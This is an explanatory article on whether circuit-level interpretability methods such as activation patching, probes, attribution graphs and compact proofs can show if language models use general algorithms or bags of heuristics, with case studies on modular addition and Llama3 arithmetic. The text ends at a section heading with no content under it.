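# Whether circuit-level analysis can reveal the heuristics behind accurate predictions by language models

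## What the question asks and how circuits are found

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. When the text is a sum, a record of moves in a board game or a question about a capital city, a good model often predicts the right answer. A right answer does not show how the network reached it. The network may follow a general rule, retrieve something it stored during training, or combine many narrow rules of thumb that together produce the right answer.

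Circuit-level analysis is a group of methods for telling these apart. Researchers look for the parts of the network that produce a given kind of answer, alter them, and observe how the output changes. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for research into the mechanisms that let a network generalise, that is, answer correctly on inputs that were not in its training data.

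### Two programs that add

Two different programs could add a pair of two-digit numbers. The first, the carrying program, uses the method children learn at school. It adds the units, writes down the last digit of the sum, carries a one if the sum is ten or more, and repeats this for each column to the left. It needs a table of the 100 single-digit sums and a few lines of instructions.

The rule-list program adds without carrying. It has 100 last-digit rules, such as "if the numbers end in 6 and 8, the answer ends in 4", and 324 range rules, such as "if the first number is between 35 and 39 and the second between 45 and 49, the answer is between 80 and 88". Every rule that applies adds one point to each answer it allows, and the program returns the answer with the most points. For 36 + 48, the last-digit rule adds a point to 4, 14, 24 and so on, the range rule adds a point to everything from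 80 to 88, and only 84 gets two points. Each range covers nine consecutive numbers, so no two numbers in it share a last digit, and exactly one answer always gets two points.

The programs agree on all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers but give different answers for three-digit numbers. For 236 + 148, the carrying program returns 384. In the rule-list program, no range rule applies, so every number ending in 4 ties with one point. If the program breaks ties by taking the smallest number, it returns 4. The last digit is still right, so the mistake partly reveals the program's method.

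A program that memorised the sums, storing all 8,100 answers in a table, would also agree with the other two. From here on, an algorithm is a procedure that can be described compactly and gives the right answer for every input in its domain. The carrying program is an algorithm whose domain is all whole numbers. (Computer scientists use the word more broadly, for any program.) A heuristic is a narrow rule that favours the right answer on some inputs without carrying out the full correct rule. Each entry in the rule list is a heuristic. For example, "ends in 4" favours 84 but also many wrong answers. The whole list is a bag of heuristics, meaning many separate heuristics whose small contributions add up to the prediction, with no single procedure coordinating them. A bag of heuristics can be accurate, and this one gets every two-digit sum right, but it is longer than the carrying program and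 covers only two-digit sums.

Three-digit sums are out-of-distribution for the rule-list program, meaning that they differ in kind from the inputs used to measure its accuracy. Machine learning has a long history of such failures. In her 2025 essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and had learned to associate rulers with malignancy, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them. The network had learned a shortcut, which is a way to reach the answer without the steps the task seems to require. This shortcut was only approximate, but shortcuts can also be exact.

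Addition involves hardly any external situation, but many prediction tasks do involve one, such as a board game, a city's streets or a set of planets. For those tasks, researchers ask whether the network has a world model, an internal representation of the situation's state and rules that it uses to make predictions. Mitchell's working description is of a compressed model that can be run forward, captures causes and yields predictions. Others use stricter definitions, and part of the later dispute depends on which definition is chosen. Mitchell uses a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that orders models by the questions they can answer. A look-up table answers only the questions stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a gravitational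 simulator can calculate how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell contrasts the orrery with Ptolemy's epicycles, the ancient scheme that reproduced the planets' motions by stacking circles on circles. She likens a bag of heuristics to the epicycles because it makes mostly accurate predictions but is awkward to use for answering other questions and hard to adapt to new situations.

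Accuracy on two-digit sums cannot distinguish the two adders. One can instead test longer numbers or disable part of each program. If the carrying program loses its carry from the units to the tens, it gets every sum whose units add up to ten or more wrong, which is 3,645 of the 8,100, or 45 per cent. If the rule list loses its rule for last digits 6 and 8, it gets only the 81 sums of numbers ending in those digits wrong, or one per cent. One can tell the programs apart by these errors, even though their answers are the same when both are intact. Researchers attempt much the same thing with language models, but it is harder because nobody wrote the program and none of its parts has a label.

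### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a number. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how several models do arithmetic, including Meta's Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token. The paper's running example, "226 − 68 =", is therefore four tokens long, and the model has to predict the fifth.

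At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, called the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out as a plain sum, here in simplified form:

stream after the last layer = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

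The additive form lets researchers treat the final vector as a total and ask how much each component contributed to it.

Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. In "226 − 68 =", the model predicts the answer from the last position, the equals sign, so attention heads have to bring information about the two numbers and the minus sign there. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron fires for certain inputs and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream.

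Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), proposed reading each neuron as an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights form a key, which matches some pattern in the text. Its output weights form a value, which favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The closer the match, the larger the neuron's activation, and the more of the value vector it adds:

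MLP output = (activation of neuron 1 × value 1) + (activation of neuron 2 × value 2) + …

A hypothetical neuron might have a key that matches additions of two odd numbers and a value that favours even numbers. It could not do a sum by itself, but its output, added to those of a few dozen neurons with different patterns, could help to pick out the right number, much as one entry in the rule list does. The architecture allows a model to work this way, because it adds up thousands of small contributions, but does not require it.

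After its final layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If 158 has the highest logit after "226 − 68 =", the model's most likely next token is the correct answer.

### From a task to a circuit

A circuit is a subset of the network's parts, with their connections, that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Researchers differ on whether the subset must be the smallest possible. Nikankin and colleagues define it as minimal, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically test only whether the subset is enough to account for the behaviour.

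Finding a circuit starts with a narrow task and a set of prompts. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 two-number arithmetic problems for each of the four basic operations to find their circuits, and another 100 per operation to evaluate them. They kept only problems that the model already answered correctly. This removes noise, but the resulting circuit describes only how the model succeeds, so its errors need separate analysis.

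Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the output of one component, say the MLP in one layer, with the saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the text mentions. The researcher then restores the component and repeats the procedure with the next one.

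The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would locate the parts that represent the language of the text. Patching between two landmarks does not reveal the parts that represent "the answer is a place", because that fact is the same in both prompts. Nikankin and colleagues paired each arithmetic prompt with a randomly chosen one that has a different result, for instance "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =". The numbers, the operation and the answer all change at once, so the experiment can detect components involved in any of them but cannot by itself separate what each component contributes.

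To rank the components one needs a number for the size of the effect. Write r for the correct answer (158) and r′ for the answer to the other sum (38), P for a probability before patching and P* for the same probability afterwards. Nikankin and colleagues use

E = ½ × [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

Suppose that patching one MLP lowers the probability of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The first fraction is 0.04/0.01 = 4, the second is 0.40/0.40 = 1, and the effect is their average, 2.5. Because the measure is relative, most of that score comes from a rise of four percentage points in the probability of 38, which remains very unlikely. Other measures would weigh the two changes differently, and Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of measure can change the conclusions.

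The direction of the patch also matters. Nikankin and colleagues insert activations from the altered prompt into the run on the original prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Noising shows which parts the behaviour needs. Denoising inserts activations from the original prompt into the altered run, and shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron fires when both words are present there. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, because disrupting either one destroys the answer. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing. Denoising is more informative when parts are redundant. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one of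 them changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the answer. A bag of heuristics can have a lot of this redundancy, so a small effect from noising one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron plays no part.

Researchers usually start with whole layers and positions, then move to individual heads and MLPs, and finally to neurons, of which a single layer of Llama3-8B has well over 10,000. A refinement called path patching changes the signal along one connection and leaves the others alone, which shows whether one component acts on another directly or through a third. Testing every connection separately is slow. Barez and colleagues describe a faster method, edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. However, these estimates are only linear approximations.

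After picking the highest-ranking components, the researcher can test them by switching off, or ablating, all the others. Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Averaging over arithmetic prompts keeps what they share and removes what is specific to this sum.

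Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

where c is the circuit, M the whole model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. NL is the normalised logit: the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. For the whole model it is always 1, because they kept only prompts on which the correct answer comes out on top.

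As an invented example, suppose that with everything ablated the correct answer has a logit of 6 and the top token has 15, so NL(∅) = 0.40. With only the circuit running, the correct answer reaches 14.1 against a top logit of 15, so NL(c) = 0.94. Then F(c) = (0.94 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.90. The formula subtracts NL(∅) because the model scores 0.40 even without the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues use the normalised logit as a proxy for accuracy, but the two can differ. Here the circuit has a faithfulness of 90 per cent, yet on its own it would get the sum wrong because another token has the top logit.

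Finding a faithful circuit does not explain how it works. A perfect search would find the right parts, with a faithfulness score of 1, whichever of the two adders a network contained. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and validating the descriptions. Patching and ablation at this stage have mostly done the decomposing. To describe an MLP neuron, researchers plot its activation across many inputs and check which tokens its value vector promotes. They then validate the description by predicting which answers will fail without the neuron and removing it, much as one would with the adders.

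### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from a model's internal activations. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector by learned weights to predict a category. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position to find where in the network the answer to a sum becomes readable. This is a good use of probes because the researchers could use the results to decide where to look.

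A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never use the property in question, and that the probe may have detected something merely correlated with it. A powerful probe may even compute the property itself. For example, the rule-list program has both numbers in memory while it runs, so a flexible enough probe could learn to determine with perfect accuracy whether the units digits add up to ten or more. But the program has no carry step, so a researcher who took the probe's success as evidence of one would be wrong.

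One safeguard is to keep the probe simple. Another is to train the same kind of probe on random labels for comparison. If it reaches 95 per cent on the real property and 90 per cent on random labels, most of its accuracy comes from its own capacity to fit labels. A stronger check is to erase or swap the part of the activation that the probe reads and observe whether the model's output changes accordingly. An unchanged output is still inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

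### Attribution graphs and causal abstraction

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, therefore uses a stand-in for the model, in which the MLPs are replaced with a larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features in the stand-in led to a particular output. Each arrow's weight is the activity of the earlier feature times the strength of its connection to the later one. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initial letters, and from those features to the answer.

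Their largest stand-in for a small 18-layer model, when run by itself, predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a test set that excluded easy cases. For any single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Matching outputs can come from different mechanisms, as the two adders showed, so the researchers also perturb features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. They report that the effects generally do, with some deviations.

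Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm that is simpler than the network. Researchers map parts of the network to the algorithm's variables, then test the mapping by checking whether interventions on both have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) sets out the formal theory. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds by carrying, and that a certain group of activations holds the carry. The carry is 0 in 31 + 42 and 1 in 36 + 48. If a researcher copies the carry from the second sum into the first, the algorithm answers 83 instead of 73. The researcher then copies the group of activations from the network's run on the second sum into its run on the first, and the hypothesis passes the test if the network also answers 83.

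Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it as its measure of faithfulness. F(c) is also called faithfulness, but it is a different quantity. Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), explain that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network when interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, and an approximate one when it is lower. A network built like the rule-list program would fail the carry test even if its sums were correct, because it has no carry to swap.

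## Modular addition in small transformers, where the circuit is a compact rule

Finding heuristics in a language model would mean little if circuit analysis found them in every network, so we need a case where a network follows a general rule and the analysis recovers it. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which the sum of a and b modulo n is the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a clock, for example, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.

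Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4 or that the numbers form a circle. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got nearly all of the rest right when tested. It could not have done that by memorising the training sums, but the test score did not show which general method it had learned.

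### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later named this procedure the Clock, and other researchers have since proposed a version of it for large language models.

The network first places each number on a circle. Write w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb). With k = 1, the numbers go once round the circle in order. With k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two points using the angle-addition identities:

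cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, the output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because whole turns do not change a cosine. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores, each with its own weight α:

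logit of c = α₁ cos w₁(a + b − c) + α₂ cos w₂(a + b − c) + …

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour covers 30°, so to add 9 + 5, 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. Their cosines are 0 and −0.866, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866, which is the point at 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

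The right answer leads its neighbours by only 0.134, and modulo 113 the lead would be only 0.0015. Adding a second frequency widens it. With k = 5, each hour covers 150°, so 1 and 3 score −0.866, which cancels their score at the first frequency. Over both frequencies, the right answer scores 2 in total, and the next-highest answers, 0 and 4, score 1 each.

The first evidence that the trained network worked this way came from its weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors that represented the numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had notable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's more than 1.4 million logits. The researchers also found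 the intermediate step in the MLP's activations, where certain directions matched cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained.

They then removed frequencies from the logits and measured the loss, the error that training minimizes. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing all the others lowered it by 70 per cent, so what the Clock account left out was mostly noise that slightly worsened the network's performance. When they instead removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of the five key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

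### Grokking

The network took time to learn the Clock. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues used their account of the finished network to define two progress measures for studying its training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, and it measures how well the Clock works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing those frequencies. While a network relies on memorised answers, removing the five frequencies should raise the loss only slightly.

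The network memorised its training examples for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the Clock, although its test performance barely changed. Test performance jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the network shed its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the Clock solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

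For several thousand passes, the network contained both a memorised table and a general rule, and neither training accuracy nor test accuracy revealed the rule. The progress measures did, but only in hindsight, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

### The Pizza algorithm and the search for a common account

Zhong and colleagues trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and, in some of them, fixed the attention so that both numbers always received equal weight. The networks with fixed attention also reached 100 per cent accuracy and often arranged the numbers on circles. But they could not easily use the Clock algorithm, which relies on attention to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b.

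The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 9 and 5 on the clock face, the midpoint is (−0.433, −0.25), which lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between the centre and the rim. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. In general, the midpoint's direction is the average of the two angles or the exact opposite of it, and doubling removes the difference between the two cases. The resulting score is

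|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor is 0.5 in this example and shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. It is zero for opposite hours because their midpoint is always the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish 9 + 3 from 8 + 2, even though the answers differ. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors, which the network corrects by combining several circles. A Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle left in place and 91.4 per cent with three. For the logits computed from a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula 75 per cent.

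Zhong and colleagues had checked that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how it does so. Each neuron in these networks applies the ReLU function, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each also has a phase φ, the angle at which it responds most strongly. Apart from the distance factor, the neurons' summed outputs approximate an integral over all phases:

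∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c)

Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. We would also expect a bag of heuristics to produce a sum of many small contributions from neurons. But here the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle, and each neuron's output phase is almost exactly twice its input phase. One formula therefore covers all the neurons of a given frequency, whereas each heuristic in a bag would need its own description.

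When Zhong and colleagues gradually relaxed the constraint on attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers on clean enough circles to count as either. The team left the remaining networks, which were just as accurate, for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. For 9 + 5 modulo 12, the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, which rules out all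 of these except 2.

Mathematicians call such lists cosets. A prime modulus like 113 has no useful ones, but a network can use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at some frequency. At frequency k = 14, adding 8 moves a number 112/113 of a turn around the circle, so the nearest neighbours of 50 are 42 and 58, followed by 34 and 66. McCracken and colleagues proved that neurons tuned to a single frequency fire on such sets, and that the network needs only a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus n to score the right answer clearly above the others. In Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with n. In most of the networks they tested, replacing first-layer neurons with idealised single-frequency ones did not reduce accuracy.

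Described this way, the network looks more like the rule-list adder, which also found its answer where "ends in 4" and "between 80 and 88" overlap. It is still an algorithm in the sense used here, because its sets all follow from one formula and a handful of frequencies, whereas the rule list needed hundreds of separate entries. But the two kinds of solution are more alike than the examples of the carrying program and the rule list made them seem.

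An overlapping group of researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded one of the Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to its MLP neurons. For the group of neurons they show, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. If they are right, the published account of the best-known circuit in the field is wrong about its middle step, which combines the two numbers. The circular representation, the key frequencies and the final sum of cosines do not depend on that step. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that none of these accounts explains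 why training finds waves.

### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is a group operation, which combines any two elements of a set into an element of the same set and can always be undone. Doing one rearrangement of objects after another is also a group operation. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in a row gives the same result as one of the 120. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

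Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks trained on such tasks use a generalised Clock. A matrix can represent a rearrangement, just as a rotation can represent a number, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On their account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with each candidate answer. Their main evidence was that each neuron's weights came from a single irreducible representation, a system of matrices that cannot be split into smaller systems.

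Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and kind of network but found neurons that test for a property of the answer, such as whether it moves the second object to fourth place. If it does, the contributions of the two inputs cancel and the neuron stays inactive. Otherwise the neuron can activate, and it then favours candidates without that property. This is closer to a collection of narrow tests than to the single matrix calculation the other team described.

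Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. For rearrangements of four objects, they could read the corners of a tetrahedron off the network's weights, and each rearrangement moves the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. For five objects, the corresponding figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, b and b′. When the inputs are x and y, the score of a candidate z is

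− Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′] × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

where the sum runs over all 25 pairs, ρ turns a rearrangement into its matrix, and a is a fixed direction. The inputs and the candidate enter only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the rearrangement that leaves everything in place exactly when z is the right answer. If the formula picks the right answer for one pair of inputs, it therefore does so for every pair.

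Both earlier observations follow from this structure. It also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The first needs only 5 corners and therefore 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

### Proofs as a test of an explanation

To compare the three explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues used a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The idea is that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than running it on every input.

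A program takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. It first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes, for each input, how far the right answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could reduce this margin. If the ideal margin is 5 and the discrepancies can remove at most 3, the real network must also get that input right. The lower bound is the share of inputs that pass this test. If the explanation is wrong, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it still holds.

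Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that every network was fully accurate. The proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds, because a single run of the idealised network covers all the pairs. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks but nothing for roughly half, and the average guarantee was 50.4 per cent. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0 per cent for every network. Many of the networks without a useful guarantee did not fit the researchers' explanation, for example because some pairs of corners had no neuron. For the 55 networks without the two defects the researchers had identified, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

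Measuring faithfulness would not have exposed this gap, because it tests only whether researchers have found the right parts. A "circuit" that consists of the whole network scores a perfect 1. A compact proof requires them to describe the computation precisely enough to predict the logits, and to prove a limit on the error from everything unexplained that holds for every input, not just on average. Checking the explanation must also take less work than checking every input. A memorised table of 14,400 answers saves no work, because one has to check each entry. A bag of heuristics may save some, since one could prove the rule-list adder correct by checking its 424 rules instead of all 8,100 sums, and noting that no range contains the same last digit twice. The test therefore measures how much an explanation compresses a network, not whether the network uses an algorithm or heuristics.

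An attempted proof can also expose a wrong explanation that interventions appear to support. Stander and colleagues had used interventions to support their coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it. But a failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because researchers have to translate an informal explanation into a program, and the translation may be at fault. Wu and colleagues concede that their version of the coset explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

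Nobody has shown that such proofs can work for a large language model. Gross and colleagues developed the method on one-layer networks without MLPs that pick the largest of a few numbers, and even there the main obstacle was that small errors accumulated and had no pattern a proof could exploit. The networks in this line of work were also favourable cases because, as *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) observes, the solutions were already well known. Researchers therefore had a candidate algorithm to look for before they examined the networks.

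## Arithmetic in Llama-3, where the circuit is many small rules

Researchers have no such advantage with a language model trained on general text. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that all four rely on a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic.

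The prompts used whole numbers from 0 to 300 and had answers that fit into a single token. For division, the correct answer was the whole-number part of the quotient. Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right, 96 per cent of subtractions, 84 per cent of multiplications and 92 per cent of divisions. The older models did poorly. Pythia-6.9B got 30 per cent of additions and 4 per cent of subtractions right. Its 75 per cent on division overstates its ability, because the answer to half of the division prompts is 0. The circuits came only from prompts that a model answered correctly, so the findings on the older models describe the minority of additions and subtractions that they got right.

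### From the numbers to the equals sign

The circuit in Llama3-8B consists of the MLPs and a few attention heads, and its faithfulness averaged 0.96. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20, and even then the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.90.

For "226 − 68 =", the computation starts in the first MLP, which works on each token separately and adds information about the number. One of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one from the first number, one from the second and one from the minus sign. When Nikankin and colleagues cut off the earlier attention that could bring other information to these three positions, the circuit performed as well as before, so the numbers apparently reach the equals sign separately.

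The model must therefore combine the operands at the last position, in the MLPs of its second half. Probes support this, since they could read the correct answer only at that position and only after the middle layers. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of these later layers and set the others to their averages, which leaves 3,200 neurons per operation to explain. The neurons differ between operations, and on average only 54 per cent of those that matter for at least one of two operations matter for both.

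### Matching neurons to rules

To see what a neuron responds to, the researchers recorded its activation for every pair of numbers and plotted the results on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that fires for even first numbers produces stripes. One that fires when a difference lies between 150 and 180 produces a diagonal band. From such plots they drew up five families of rules:

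- range rules, such as a result between 240 and 270;
- remainder rules, such as a result divisible by 8;
- digit patterns, such as a result whose last two digits are 64;
- equal operands, which in subtraction favours the answer 0;
- small sets of unrelated results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8, which they used only for division.

Some of these neurons are direct: their value vectors promote answers that fit the rule. The neuron for results between 240 and 270, for example, most strongly promotes 254, 255 and 253. Others are indirect. One in layer 16 fires when the second number in a subtraction ends in 8, but the tokens it promotes most are 369, 271 and 761, which have no evident connection with that pattern. Such a neuron presumably contributes by passing information to later neurons.

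An automatic procedure matched neurons to rules. If a rule applies to 9,000 prompts, for example, the procedure takes the 9,000 prompts on which a neuron is most active and calculates the fraction that the rule covers. The neuron matches the rule if this score is at least 0.6. For direct rules, the procedure first multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that its value vector gives to the correct answer, so that the score reflects how much the neuron contributes to that answer. A neuron can match several rules, and about 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons per operation matched at least one.

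That figure is impressive, but the threshold behind it is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.1 on a rule that covers a tenth of the prompts, and about 0.5 on "the first number is even". Nikankin and colleagues had no independent way to tell which neurons truly follow a rule, so they chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand.

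The score for direct rules also mixes what a neuron detects with what it writes. A neuron that fired equally for all sums, but whose value vector favoured numbers ending in 4, would match the rule "the result ends in 4" without detecting anything about the result. If a neuron does detect a property of the result, some of the arithmetic must already have happened before it fires. The label gives the condition but doesn't explain how the network computes it, which is what the rival accounts of addition try to explain.

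### How overlapping rules pick out 158

One neuron that the paper reports fires for results between 150 and 180. It applies to 226 − 68 but favours about 30 other answers too. To see how such rules could settle on 158, add two invented ones, "the result ends in 8" and "the result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3", and give each an invented number of points:

| Rule | Points | 158 | 168 | 155 | 188 |
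|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 (reported) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 (invented) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Remainder of 2 after division by 3 (invented) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

No single rule identifies 158, but it is the only number that fits all three. Without the remainder rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. Without the range rule, it would tie with 128, 188 and every other number that differs from it by a multiple of 30. In the real model, dozens of neurons may support the same answer, so losing one rule may not change the prediction.

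Nikankin and colleagues used a separate description for each kind of neuron, whereas one formula per frequency covered the modular-addition neurons. They regard the mechanism as somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation, because the model seems to have memorised many rules instead of many answers.

### Switching the rules off

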